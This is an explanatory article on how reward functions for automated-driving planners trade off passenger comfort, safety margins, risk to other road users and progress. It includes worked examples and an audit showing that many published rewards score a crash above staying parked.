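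Peng and colleagues interviewed 27 people aged over 60 after a 20-minute ride around Delft in a van they believed was automated, though a hidden person was driving it. When the van encountered other road users, participants appeared to associate comfort and feeling safe mainly with keeping enough distance from other cars, cyclists and pedestrians. They also preferred early, smooth braking.

Measuring fear from facial expressions or skin conductance would avoid having to ask passengers about it. Van Elburg and colleagues recorded faces with a webcam and analysed them with emotion-recognition software. Of the 24 people whose faces the software could analyse, 15 showed no detectable reaction to the critical event. Eight of the other nine showed a "happy" expression, and fear was never the dominant emotion. Skin conductance was more promising. A model that combined it with the car's motion predicted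 the knob ratings well. But sweat glands respond in similar ways to fear, motion sickness and mental effort, so a high reading doesn't show what the planner needs to fix.

### Liking the way the car drives

A passenger can find a style comfortable and still prefer another. Horn and colleagues took 36 people around a test track in an automated Volkswagen Golf that could slow down in three ways. One was a single, steady application of the brakes. Another copied a professional chauffeur, who first eased off the accelerator, let the car coast for about two seconds and then braked gently. Both peaked at 1 m/s². (The third was a firmer version of the chauffeur's method, peaking at 1.5.)

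Participants rated all three versions as comfortable. They seemed to prefer the single brake application when the car stopped at a stop sign, but they chose the gentler chauffeur's version as their personal favourite more often than either of the others.

Many designers assume that people want a car that drives as they do. Peng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*, tested this with 24 drivers in a motion simulator. Each person rode along a copy of a British road in three driving styles: a recording of a defensive driver, a recording of an aggressive one, and a machine-learning controller that felt more robotic. On one day they rated the comfort of the ride on each of 24 stretches of road from −5 to +5, and on another day its "naturalness", meaning how close it was to their own driving. They also drove the route themselves.

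Peak sideways acceleration mattered most. When it was one standard deviation higher, comfort was 0.93 points lower and naturalness 0.81 points lower. Higher jerk along the road was linked to greater comfort, as in the pulse experiment, but not to naturalness. Passengers were more comfortable when the car's speed was close to their own, but less comfortable when its sideways jerk was.

The measured movements together explained only 11% of the variation in comfort ratings. Adding the identity of the rater and which of the three driving styles was used raised this to 47%. This suggests that a single comfort formula may not work for everybody. However, the simulated road had no interactions with other traffic, and the differences between styles might be easier to measure on a busy street.

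The evidence suggests that people prefer a calmer car. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) found that people tended to prefer a car that drove significantly more defensively than they did. *Understanding and Improving User Comfort in Automated Driving* (Peng, 2024) reports that even thrill-seekers in the British simulator experiment rated the defensive style as the most comfortable.

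Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 14 people drive a simulated motorway and then adjust an automated car until they liked it. The automated drives were slower and smoother than the participants' own, with larger gaps to the car ahead and a more central position in the lane. Some of these differences may come from the software. The settings described in the paper covered behaviours such as overtaking and following distance, but not lane position, so the participants can't have chosen the more central position directly.

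There are exceptions to the calmer-car rule. Peng and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Hartwich and colleagues in which drivers aged 65 to 84 preferred a car that drove faster than they did. (Letting passengers choose a style, and learning a reward function from their choices, come up in a later section.)

### The trip as a whole

Passengers can be content with a trip even if they are uncomfortable at times. Nine of the 27 people in Delft described both comfort and discomfort. For example, the van bounced over speed bumps, but they still found the ride comfortable overall. Many also complained about things a planner doesn't control, such as the heat and the blurry screens that replaced windows.

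What people want also depends on why they are travelling. One participant would like a relaxed drive on holiday, but would want to hurry if she were late for an appointment, even "driving through the orange light". Wanting to hurry corresponds to a larger $W$ in the motion-sickness formula. Rajesh and colleagues trained planners with values from 4 to 16 to represent different driving styles, but the same person might want different values for different trips.

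Arriving matters most of all, and the share of the route completed is a poor stand-in for it, as the taxi that always stops halfway showed. Knox and colleagues write that share as a reward for each step:

$$p_t = \frac{L_{t-1} - L_t}{L_0}$$

Here $L_t$ is the length of route remaining after step $t$, and $L_0$ is the length of the whole route. If a car stops permanently 5 km into a 10 km trip, the planner has earned half of the progress reward, but the passenger may be worse off than if they had stayed home, since home and the destination are now each 5 km away. If the destination is a pharmacy, the loss also depends on whether the passenger needs urgent medicine or a snack. The car is unlikely to have this information, though Knox and colleagues suggest that passengers could choose to indicate when a trip is especially important.

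### Asking passengers or watching what they do

Ratings are useful because only the passenger knows how the ride felt. The knob ratings reflected the pedestrian at the stop sign, for example, which the car's accelerations would not have shown. A continuous rating also shows when the ride went wrong, which a designer needs to know to fix the problem.

But people give the answers they think are expected, misunderstand questions and adjust their opinions to fit what they have already done. They are also influenced by suggestion. Before the final runs of their experiment, van Elburg and colleagues told participants that the car might now hit a pedestrian, which wasn't true. One participant then thought the car was driving more aggressively, and was surprised to learn that the run was identical to an earlier one.

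Star ratings at the end of a ride are easy to collect, but they reduce the whole ride to one number, and averaging them loses more information. If 96 of 100 passengers give five stars and 4 terrified passengers give one, the average is 4.84. If 84 give five stars and 16 mildly bored passengers give four, the average is also 4.84. A planner rewarded for the average rating would therefore receive the same reward for both services, even though only the first terrified any passengers.

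Knox and colleagues suggest measuring satisfaction by behaviour, such as whether a passenger uses the service again. Observing people is generally a better way to learn what they will do than asking them to predict it. Repeat use also takes money and time, so it is harder to fake than a five-star rating given out of politeness.

Repeat bookings are an imperfect measure of satisfaction because people book rides for many reasons. A passenger may keep using a taxi service that frightens them because it is cheap, or stop using one they like because they have moved house. It can also take weeks to find out whether a passenger books again, and the booking record doesn't show which bend or braking put them off.

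Takeovers are quicker to observe, but they miss a lot of discomfort. Every participant in the stop-sign experiment had a big red emergency button within reach. Nobody pressed it or mentioned wanting to, even though the ratings showed clear discomfort. If interventions had been the only measure, every drive would have counted as satisfactory. Counting every takeover as a failure is also a mistake, because the trust study showed that people sometimes take over as a sensible precaution rather than out of dissatisfaction.

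Even relaxed behaviour is hard to interpret. Peng and colleagues expected willingness to read or work in the car to be a sign of comfort, but many of their participants enjoyed the ride and still wanted to watch the road. For some of them, watching may have added to their comfort.

Ratings and behaviour can also agree and still mislead the designer. A passenger who enjoys speeding may give the ride five stars and book the same car again the next day. Both measures would accurately reflect that passenger's satisfaction but omit the added danger to a pedestrian on the route.

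## What safety means and how it is measured

Passenger satisfaction can leave out the danger to a pedestrian on the route, so a planner needs a separate measure of safety. Researchers use the word "safety" for four different things:

- *Harm* is injury or death that actually happens.
- *Risk* is harm that might happen. The usual measure is the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity.
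- A *margin* is the distance or time between the car and a possible collision.
- *Rule compliance* means obeying traffic law.

A car that runs a red light at a blind junction takes a large risk and breaks the law, but causes no harm if nothing is coming. A car waiting at a red light can do everything right and still have a lorry hit it from behind. In a slow queue, the margins between cars are tiny, but the risk is low because a bump at walking pace rarely hurts anyone. A car driving at the speed limit past a row of parked vans obeys the law and keeps clear of everyone its sensors can detect, but a child could still step out from between the vans.

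Obeying a traffic rule can increase risk. Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road with a solid centre line and an empty oncoming lane. Crossing the line gives the cyclist more room and lowers the risk, but it breaks the rule unless the law makes an exception. A planner with a heavy penalty for crossing the line and a light one for small gaps would stay in its lane and squeeze past. Abouelazm and colleagues, in their review of driving rewards, keep traffic rules separate from safety because the law can change with the situation. They found that published rewards generally had no way to relax a rule. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) notes that road users and policymakers may also rank safety, legality and efficiency differently.

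### Why collisions teach a planner so little

A penalty for collisions is tied directly to harm, but serious collisions are very rare. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put the chance of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving. At 30 miles per hour, a million hours is 30 million miles. A car with that fatality rate would have about a 37% chance of driving that far without a death, and its record would then match that of a car that never kills anyone. Testing for a rate a thousand times lower would take about 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to repeat the test whenever they changed the planning software.

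A planner can crash in simulation without doing real damage, but its crashes become rarer as it improves, so it gets fewer examples of the mistakes it still makes. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) stores the planner's experiences and replays the high-risk ones more often during training. This makes better use of rare events, but it can't add dangers that never occurred in the training data.

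Another problem with collision penalties is that they come at the end, like a reward for reaching the destination, and don't show which earlier decision mattered. A car that misses a cyclist by a hand's width gets no penalty.

A fixed penalty is also the same for a scrape in a car park and a crash at high speed. One published alternative multiplies the penalty by v² + 0.5, where v is the car's speed in metres per second (m/s). A crash at 10 m/s then gets a penalty about 22 times as large as one at 2 m/s. This accounts for severity, but the planner still learns nothing from the penalty until it crashes.

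### Time to collision

Designers therefore add measures that give a warning before a crash. The most common is *time to collision*, the number of seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and direction. For one car behind another, it is the gap divided by the difference in speed:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_r - v_f}$$

Here $d$ is the gap, and $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars. If the rear car is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres behind a car travelling at 14 m/s, the time to collision (TTC) is 30 / 6 = 5 seconds. A typical reward has no penalty when the TTC is above some threshold and a penalty proportional to 1/TTC below it, so the penalty at 1 second is twice the penalty at 2 seconds.

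The measure fails when one car follows another closely at the same speed. At 30 m/s with a gap of 15 metres, as for the car behind the lorry described earlier, the time to collision is infinite and the penalty is zero. Suppose the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car does the same one second later. When the rear car starts braking, the gap is 11 metres and the time to collision is 1.4 seconds. The cars collide 2.4 seconds after the front car starts braking, with a speed difference of 29 km/h.

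*Headway* is the time the rear car needs to cover the gap at its present speed. It would have revealed the problem, since it was only half a second throughout the period before the braking. Abouelazm and colleagues cite research favoring time to collision, because a low value always requires an immediate response, whereas a short headway may not be critical. Time to collision is useful for showing that a crash is close, while headway shows how little time the rear car would have to react if the car ahead braked suddenly.

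### A following distance that allows for braking

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Its rule for following another car gives the smallest gap at which the rear car can still stop in time if the front car brakes suddenly:

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}} \right]_+$$

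- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time.
- $a_{\text{acc}}$ is the hardest the rear car might accelerate before it responds.
- $b_{\min}$ is the least it will then brake.
- $b_{\max}$ is the hardest the front car might brake.
- The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the response time is 1 second, the acceleration is 2 m/s², and the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s². The safe distance is then 30 + 1 + 128 − 56.25, or about 103 metres, so the 15-metre gap is far too short.

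The assumed response time makes a large difference:

| Response time | Safe distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 65 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 79 m |
| 1 second | 103 m |
| 2 seconds | 152 m |

A planner that can respond in 0.2 seconds may follow much more closely than a person, but only if its sensors and brakes are that fast. Assumptions about braking matter just as much. *PALCAS* (Ibork, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses RSS distances to reward a system that advises cars on when to change lanes. It assumes a response time of 0.2 seconds, acceleration of 2.6 m/s² and braking of 4.5 m/s² for both cars. With those numbers, the safe distance at 30 m/s is only 9.5 metres, so the 15-metre gap in the earlier example would earn no penalty, even though those cars collided.

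Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. If the front car brakes harder than $b_{\max}$, the guarantee no longer holds. If designers set $b_{\max}$ extremely high, the planner must treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic can't flow normally. They want regulators to choose the values.

RSS also specifies what to do when the gap becomes too short. The rear car may accelerate at no more than $a_{\text{acc}}$ during the response time, and must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, as long as the assumptions hold and the front car doesn't reverse. Hasuo (2022) writes in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that this approach is appealing because it breaks safety down into conditions that engineers can check, and the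 absence of collisions follows as a theorem.

The theorem doesn't cover every collision. A car with traffic on all sides can't stop a neighbour from swerving into it, so RSS aims only to ensure that the car never causes an accident. It also requires the car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. Passengers could still be hurt by someone else's mistake even if the planner complied fully.

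The training reward must also reflect how unsafe a gap is, so Ibork and colleagues penalise the shortfall from the safe distance as a fraction of that distance. With a safe distance of 103 metres, a 15-metre gap scores −0.85 and a 90-metre gap scores −0.13.

### A reward for avoiding risky situations

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, built a more elaborate reward from the same distances. It adds two penalties, one for being close to another vehicle or obstacle and one for being unable to stop in time:

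$$R_{\text{risk}} = -0.5\,P_{\text{geom}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{dyn}}$$

Both penalties use the same formula, except at crossings:

$$P = \frac{1}{\left(1 + (g_x/r_x)^{p_x} + (g_y/r_y)^{p_y}\right)^{4}}$$

Here $g_x$ and $g_y$ are the clear gaps along and across the road, each calculated as the distance between the two centres minus the distance at which the bodies would touch. The values $r_x$ and $r_y$ are the desired gaps. The exponents $p_x$ and $p_y$ are 2 or 4, depending on whether the gap along the road or across it matters more. The penalty is 1 when the vehicles touch and almost 0 when they are far apart. (A negative gap has to count as zero. Otherwise the even exponents would turn it into a large positive number, and a car directly behind another would get almost no penalty.)

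The closeness penalty $P_{\text{geom}}$ uses fixed desired gaps of 2 metres along the road and 0.5 metres across it. The stopping penalty $P_{\text{dyn}}$ uses desired gaps that depend on speed. Behind a moving car, the desired gap along the road, $r_x$, is the RSS distance. For an oncoming car, it is the sum of both cars' stopping distances, and for a stationary obstacle it is the car's own stopping distance. Similar calculations give the desired gap to the side.

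Suppose one car follows another in the same lane, both at the researchers' target speed of 4 m/s. With their settings, the RSS distance is 4.7 metres. At a gap of 2 metres, the closeness penalty is 0.06 and the stopping penalty is 0.88, so the risk reward is −0.47 per step. At a gap of 6 metres, the risk reward is about −0.003. The following car makes the same progress in both cases, so the planner can raise its score by dropping back.

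When two vehicles' paths cross, the stopping penalty uses time to collision instead, calculated for circles drawn around the vehicles and assuming that both accelerate towards each other:

$$P_{\text{dyn}} = -\log_{10}\left[\max\left(0.1,\ \min\left(\frac{\text{TTC}}{7},\ 1\right)\right)\right]$$

The penalty is 0 at 7 seconds or more, 0.3 at 3.5 seconds and 1 at 0.7 seconds or less.

The penalty at each step counts only the riskiest neighbour. This keeps the penalty from becoming enormous on a busy street, but it can hide danger. The planner can lower its penalty by moving away from the worst hazard even if it halves its distance to the second-worst, as long as the second-worst doesn't become the worst.

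Abouelazm and colleagues tested the reward in CARLA, a driving simulator, at junctions without traffic lights. They trained planners on seven junctions and tested them on three others. One planner's reward covered collisions, traffic rules, progress, driving style and comfort, and another's added the risk term to these.

| Traffic density | Risk term | Collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal |
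|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | 35.5% | 0.2% | 64.0% |
| 0.5 | Yes | 19.6% | 7.3% | 73.1% |
| 0.75 | No | 53.9% | 0.1% | 45.5% |
| 0.75 | Yes | 30.5% | 8.9% | 60.6% |
| 1.0 | No | 62.7% | 0.0% | 36.3% |
| 1.0 | Yes | 38.8% | 12.8% | 48.4% |

The reported 21% average reduction in collisions is a drop of 21 percentage points, from about 51% of drives to 30%, or about two-fifths in relative terms. However, the share of drives in which the car left the road rose by nearly 10 points, so the net improvement across both kinds of failure was about 11 points.

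They call the extra departures a necessary trade-off, but the reward itself may explain some of them. The risk term gives the planner gradual warning of other vehicles, but there is only a small penalty for drifting from the lane centre, and the main penalty comes once the car has left the road. Collisions had much the same problem. Departures would matter more beside a pavement full of people than beside grass, and this reward doesn't distinguish between the two.

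The risk term clearly helped, but a planner that crashes in 39% of drives through heavy traffic is far from ready for real streets. The term was also designed for vehicles and obstacles. It does not cover rules such as yielding to pedestrians at crossings, which the researchers left to other work.

### Whose risk counts

Moving away from one person can mean moving closer to another. Suppose an automated car with one passenger is overtaking a cyclist while another car approaches in the opposite lane. It can pass close to the cyclist, drive in the middle of its lane or move toward the centre line. The invented numbers below are each person's risk of serious injury, in chances per ten million:

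| Position | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| Middle of the lane | 2 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| Near the centre line | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

A planner that counts only the risk to people on board passes close to the cyclist. If it adds up everyone's risk, it keeps the car in the middle of the lane. If the risk to any one person is limited to 4, the car has to move toward the centre line. A limit of 2 would rule out all three positions, so the car would have to wait behind the cyclist.

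Adding up everyone's risk also means that a full car would give cyclists less room than a nearly empty one. With five passengers on board, the totals become 14, 16 and 21, so the planner passes close to the cyclist after all.

Adding up expected harm is a common approach. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, point to Google and Waymo patents for methods that multiply the size of each possible harm, including harm to pedestrians, by its probability and sum the results. These patents describe possible designs and don't show how the companies' cars drive. Krügel and Uhl argue that summing harms this way is an ethical choice. People who all prefer one certain death to two could still reasonably disagree about whether a one-in-two chance of one death is better than a one-in-three chance of two.

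### Planners that distribute risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that calculates each road user's risk as the probability of a collision times the harm it would cause. The harm estimate comes from US crash data and depends on speed, mass, the angle and area of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. It excludes age and sex.

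Mass matters because the lighter vehicle's velocity changes more in a crash. If a 1.5-tonne car and a 15-tonne lorry collide head-on, each at 10 m/s, then under the harm model the car's velocity changes by about 18 m/s and the lorry's by about 2 m/s.

The planner discards any trajectory that puts someone above a maximum acceptable risk, unless every option does. It then adds four terms, along with costs for comfort and slow progress:

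$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

- $J_B$ is the average risk across all road users.
- $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between pairs of people.
- $J_M$ depends on the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely.
- $J_R$ reduces the weight on people who are responsible for the danger, such as those who break traffic rules.

In the cyclist example, the average risk is lowest in the middle of the lane, at 2.7, compared with 3 near the centre line. But the average difference in risk between people is 2.7 in the middle and 0 near the centre line. With equal weights on these two terms, the car moves toward the centre line. If the weight on equality is high enough, the planner can choose a risk of 5 for everybody over risks of 2, 2 and 3, even though all three people would be worse off.

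Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner, using equal weights, with a selfish one in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the car's own risk was similar under both planners, while pedestrians and cyclists faced much less risk under the equal-weight planner. In the simulated crashes, however, the harm to people outside the car was similar under both. There were too few crashes to settle the matter, but a lower calculated risk may not mean less harm.

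The responsibility term played no part in that test because the simulated road users couldn't react to the car. It is also the hardest term to defend. Geisslinger and colleagues note the difference between a careless pedestrian and one who is running for their life. Because the harm model ignores age, a small child who runs into the road could also get the same reduced weight as a reckless adult.

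Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) object to the whole scheme in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, the objection is that some of the principles are taken out of context and can directly oppose each other. The cyclist example shows such a conflict between the average and equality. The weights determine which principle takes priority, and Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights to a future social consensus.

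Tolksdorf and colleagues also object that the planner estimates everyone's risk from the car's point of view. An automated car may detect that it has room to pull in front of another vehicle, but the other driver cannot predict the move if the car emerges from their blind spot. Their planner therefore calculates the risk from both points of view and minimises the average.

In 683 simulated scenarios, a planner that considered the risk to both the car and other road users raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7%, compared with a planner that considered only the car's risk. It lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. A planner that considered only the risk to other road users did worst overall, because it greatly increased the car's risk without consistently reducing theirs much further.

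These percentages measure changes in the value of the formula that the planner was minimising, not in the number of people hurt. The researchers also set by hand how uncertain other drivers were about the car's movements. The simulated vehicles didn't react to the car at all, whereas a surprised driver might swerve or brake. The study therefore can't show whether driving more predictably prevents crashes.

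Surveys give some idea of what people would accept. Krügel and Uhl asked a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany to position an automated car between two other road users. They told participants that a collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved, and that it was least likely if the car was in the middle. On average, people moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers, even when they imagined riding in the automated car themselves. In a follow-up with 108 of the participants, 92% correctly said that the middle was safest for the automated car, so a misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the result.

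People seem less generous when a crash is unavoidable, perhaps because small risks are easier to accept than certain harm. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, asked people to decide as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, and found that they tended to protect themselves. But both studies used hypothetical scenarios, and participants risked nothing by moving a car on a screen.

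## Adding the terms: what the weights say about acceptable risk

To trade a passenger's comfort against a cyclist's risk, a planner needs both in the same score. The commonest method is a weighted sum, in which the designer multiplies each attribute by a fixed number, its *weight*, and adds up the results. Abouelazm and colleagues write it like this in their review of driving rewards:

$$r = w_{\text{safety}}\,r_{\text{safety}} + w_{\text{progress}}\,r_{\text{progress}} + w_{\text{comfort}}\,r_{\text{comfort}} + w_{\text{rules}}\,r_{\text{rules}}$$

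Most of the publications that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed add the terms without explicit weights. The size of each term still acts as a weight, so their objection that this gives safety the same weight as progress isn't quite right. LeTS-Drive, a research planner for crowded streets, uses a plain sum but penalizes collisions far more than changes in speed. Its collision term is −1000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second, and its term for speeding up or slowing down is −0.1.

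### Weights are exchange rates

The ratio of two weights determines how much of one term offsets a given amount of the other. In the earlier example, the car earned 1 point per 10 metres and lost 2 per second of hard braking, so a second of hard braking cancelled out 20 metres of progress. Multiplying every term by ten would not change the planner's choices, because only the ratios matter.

An attribute the designer leaves out has a weight of zero, so the planner can give up any amount of it for the smallest gain elsewhere. Counting something twice also changes its effective weight. Knox and colleagues give the example of a formula with one penalty for collisions and another for repair bills. Both penalties include damage to the car, so the formula counts that damage twice but a pedestrian's injuries only once.

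A weight shows how much a term matters only if the term's unit is known. The reward function published with the CARLA driving simulator in 2017 gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage. Knox and colleagues describe the damage as a number from 0 to 1, in which case wrecking the car would cancel only 0.02 millimetres of progress. If the damage instead ran into the hundreds of thousands, a crash would cancel several metres.

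The length of a time step also affects how much a collision penalty matters. CIRL, another planner trained in CARLA, gets one point per km/h of speed every tenth of a second and loses 100 points for hitting a vehicle. At 60 km/h it gets 600 points a second, so the collision penalty equals the reward for a sixth of a second of driving. With twice as many steps per second and the same formula, it would equal the reward for a twelfth of a second.

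### The price of a hard brake

Suppose a hard brake costs $c$ and a crash costs $C$. The probability of a crash is $p_0$ if the car carries on and $p_1$ if it brakes. Braking has the higher expected return when

$$c + p_1 C < p_0 C, \qquad \text{so when } p_0 - p_1 > \frac{c}{C}$$

The planner therefore brakes only if braking lowers the probability of a crash by more than $c/C$. With $c = 0.1$, that threshold is 1% if $C = 10$ and one in a million if $C = 100{,}000$.

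A threshold of 1% can lead to frequent crashes because a car makes this choice many times a day. Suppose it meets 100 situations a day in which braking would remove a risk just under its threshold. If it carried on each time, it would crash about once a day with $C = 10$ and about once in 27 years with $C = 100{,}000$.

Designers sometimes describe a large crash penalty as if it put safety beyond trade. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, uses a large penalty to ensure that avoiding collisions dominates every other objective. But any finite penalty in a sum has a price, and enough comfort or progress can outweigh a small enough risk. (Gates and priority orders, which the next section covers, are attempts to avoid this.)

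A larger collision penalty doesn't guarantee a stricter formula. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained two driving networks that differed only in their rewards. One had a collision coefficient of 0.5 and no penalty for discomfort, while the other had 3.0 for collisions and 0.05 for discomfort. The first has the smaller collision penalty, but its reward penalizes hard braking only through any delay it causes, so braking hard is worthwhile for almost any reduction in risk.

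The $C$ in the threshold has to include every other effect that a crash has on the total reward. In most simulators a crash ends the drive, so the car also loses whatever reward it would have earned afterwards. But if the rest of the drive would bring only penalties, crashing avoids them. One 2019 formula for driving in a roundabout subtracts 0.1 points every tenth of a second and 10 points for a collision. A car stuck behind an obstacle for much more than 10 seconds would lose fewer points by driving into it. Abouelazm and colleagues warn about this fault in progress rewards generally.

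Discounting can weaken the crash penalty further. CIRL's training multiplies rewards by 0.9 for each tenth of a second of delay. A crash three seconds away therefore counts for only 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, of its penalty, while the discomfort of braking now counts in full. Braking would be most useful at that point, but the threshold is then about 24 times as high as $c/C$.

### The indifference point

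The same reasoning applies to a whole trip. Take a 10 km trip worth +1 if the car arrives, 0 if it stays parked and −$C$ if it crashes halfway. If the car arrives with probability $p$, driving and staying parked have equal expected returns when

$$p \times 1 + (1-p)(-C) = 0, \qquad \text{so } \frac{p}{1-p} = C$$

The left side of the second equation is the number of successful trips per crash. At the indifference point there are $C$ successful trips of 10 km for each crash, plus the 5 km that the car covered before crashing, so

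$$\text{distance per collision} = (C + 0.5) \times 10 \text{ km}$$

| Crash penalty $C$ | Driving breaks even with parking at |
|---|---|
| 10 | 105 km per collision |
| 1,000 | 10,005 km per collision |
| 100,000 | 1,000,005 km per collision |

A car that travels farther than this distance between collisions scores better by driving than by not driving. The table in the trust study had the same kind of break-even point, at a 75% chance of handling a pedestrian safely.

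The result depends on the length of the trip. If a 1 km trip is also worth +1, the distances in the table shrink to a tenth, so the formula makes ten times as many crashes per kilometre acceptable on trips of that length. *CORAL* (Saleem and Kim, 2026), which trains a planner in stages, avoids this by making the arrival bonus proportional to route length, except on the very shortest routes. But it also raises the bonus from stage to stage, until it is 2.6 times its initial size. Unless the crash penalty rises with it, the break-even distance gets shorter as training advances.

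### Testing published rewards

Knox and colleagues turned these calculations into two tests. The first checks whether a reward function ranks two drives as nearly everyone would. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway, and in the other it stays parked. The second test calculates the indifference point and compares it with the crash rates of human drivers.

Knox and colleagues examined ten reward functions in detail, and nine contained enough information to calculate the returns. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. One of the seven came from a racing video game, and they say it should not be judged by road standards. The other six were for ordinary driving.

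The table shows five of the nine, including the two that passed. "Junction" is a 2018 formula for crossing junctions where the view may be blocked.

| Reward function | Crashes halfway | Stays parked | Arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout (2019) | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| CARLA (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| LeTS-Drive (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Junction (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

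(For LeTS-Drive's crash, Knox and colleagues print −516, which omits the part of the penalty that depends on speed. Their indifference point matches the full figure of −2,342.)

The formulas that failed reward every moment of driving, and those rewards add up to far more than the collision penalty. At its best speed of 5 m/s, the roundabout planner earns about 5 points every tenth of a second, so a 10-point collision penalty cancels the reward from a fifth of a second of driving. By the time the car crashes, it has already earned over 600 points. A designer can miss this imbalance by comparing a single step of good driving with a single crash, because +5 against −10 looks reasonable.

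In LeTS-Drive, driving and parking earn the same expected reward when 96% of trips succeed. Its trips are 40 metres long, so this equals one collision every 1.02 km. For the junction formula, the two are equal at one collision every 0.11 km.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk US drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions, LeTS-Drive's, would favour driving over parking for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as those drunk teenagers.

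These estimates are rough because Knox and colleagues assumed a 1 km trip where a publication gave no length, and a simulator may count small bumps that nobody would report to the police. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a factor of 2,000.

The score for staying parked is more questionable. LeTS-Drive's reward deducts a point for every second the car waits, and Knox and colleagues let it wait for two minutes. If the car could decline the trip and score 0, even a perfect drive, at −31, would score worse than staying parked, so the formula would never favour driving.

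### Newer formulas

Knox and colleagues tested research rewards published by 2021, so their results don't show how any company weighs a crash in its cars. Nobody seems to have repeated the tests on a large set of newer formulas. In 2024, Abouelazm and colleagues looked for a general method of validating driving rewards and found only Knox and colleagues' manual checks, some of which they consider impractical for complex driving. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) catalogues the reward terms in around 100 papers that used CARLA but doesn't audit them.

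In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a planner on a map of Tartu, Estonia, using self-play, in which the other moving cars in the simulation used the same policy. The planner earns 0.25 points at each waypoint, with waypoints about 5 seconds apart. It loses up to 1 + 0.1v points for a collision, where v is the speed in m/s.

At 10 m/s the waypoints are about 50 metres apart, so the planner earns 5 points per kilometre and loses 2 for a crash. Ignoring some much smaller rewards, this means driving scores higher than parking as long as the car covers more than 0.4 km per crash. A crash halfway through a 400-metre drive scores −1, which is worse than parking, but a crash halfway through a 1 km drive scores +0.5, so this formula also fails the first test on the longer drive.

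The reduction in crash risk needed to justify hard braking is also high. Acceleration or braking above 3 m/s² carries a penalty of up to 0.01 points every tenth of a second, so one second of hard braking at the maximum penalty loses 0.1 points. A crash loses 2 points, so that second of braking improves the expected score only if it lowers the chance of a crash by more than 5 percentage points, or somewhat less once the waypoints lost in a crash are counted. Gentler braking has no comfort penalty, so the reward favors slowing down early.

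*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for success and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Counting only these terms, a car that succeeds on 37.5% of trips and hits a pedestrian on the rest would average 0 points, the same as a parked car if parking scores 0. The reward function alone would therefore protect pedestrians very little, though the whole system may behave differently because safe reinforcement learning usually adds separate limits on risk.

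A trained planner can be much safer than its reward function requires. Sisask and colleagues based their reward on the one for Gigaflow, a large self-play simulator. Cusumano-Towner et al. report in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* that the policy trained in Gigaflow averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. Most of the time, a car gives up almost no reward by avoiding a crash, so even a small penalty is enough.

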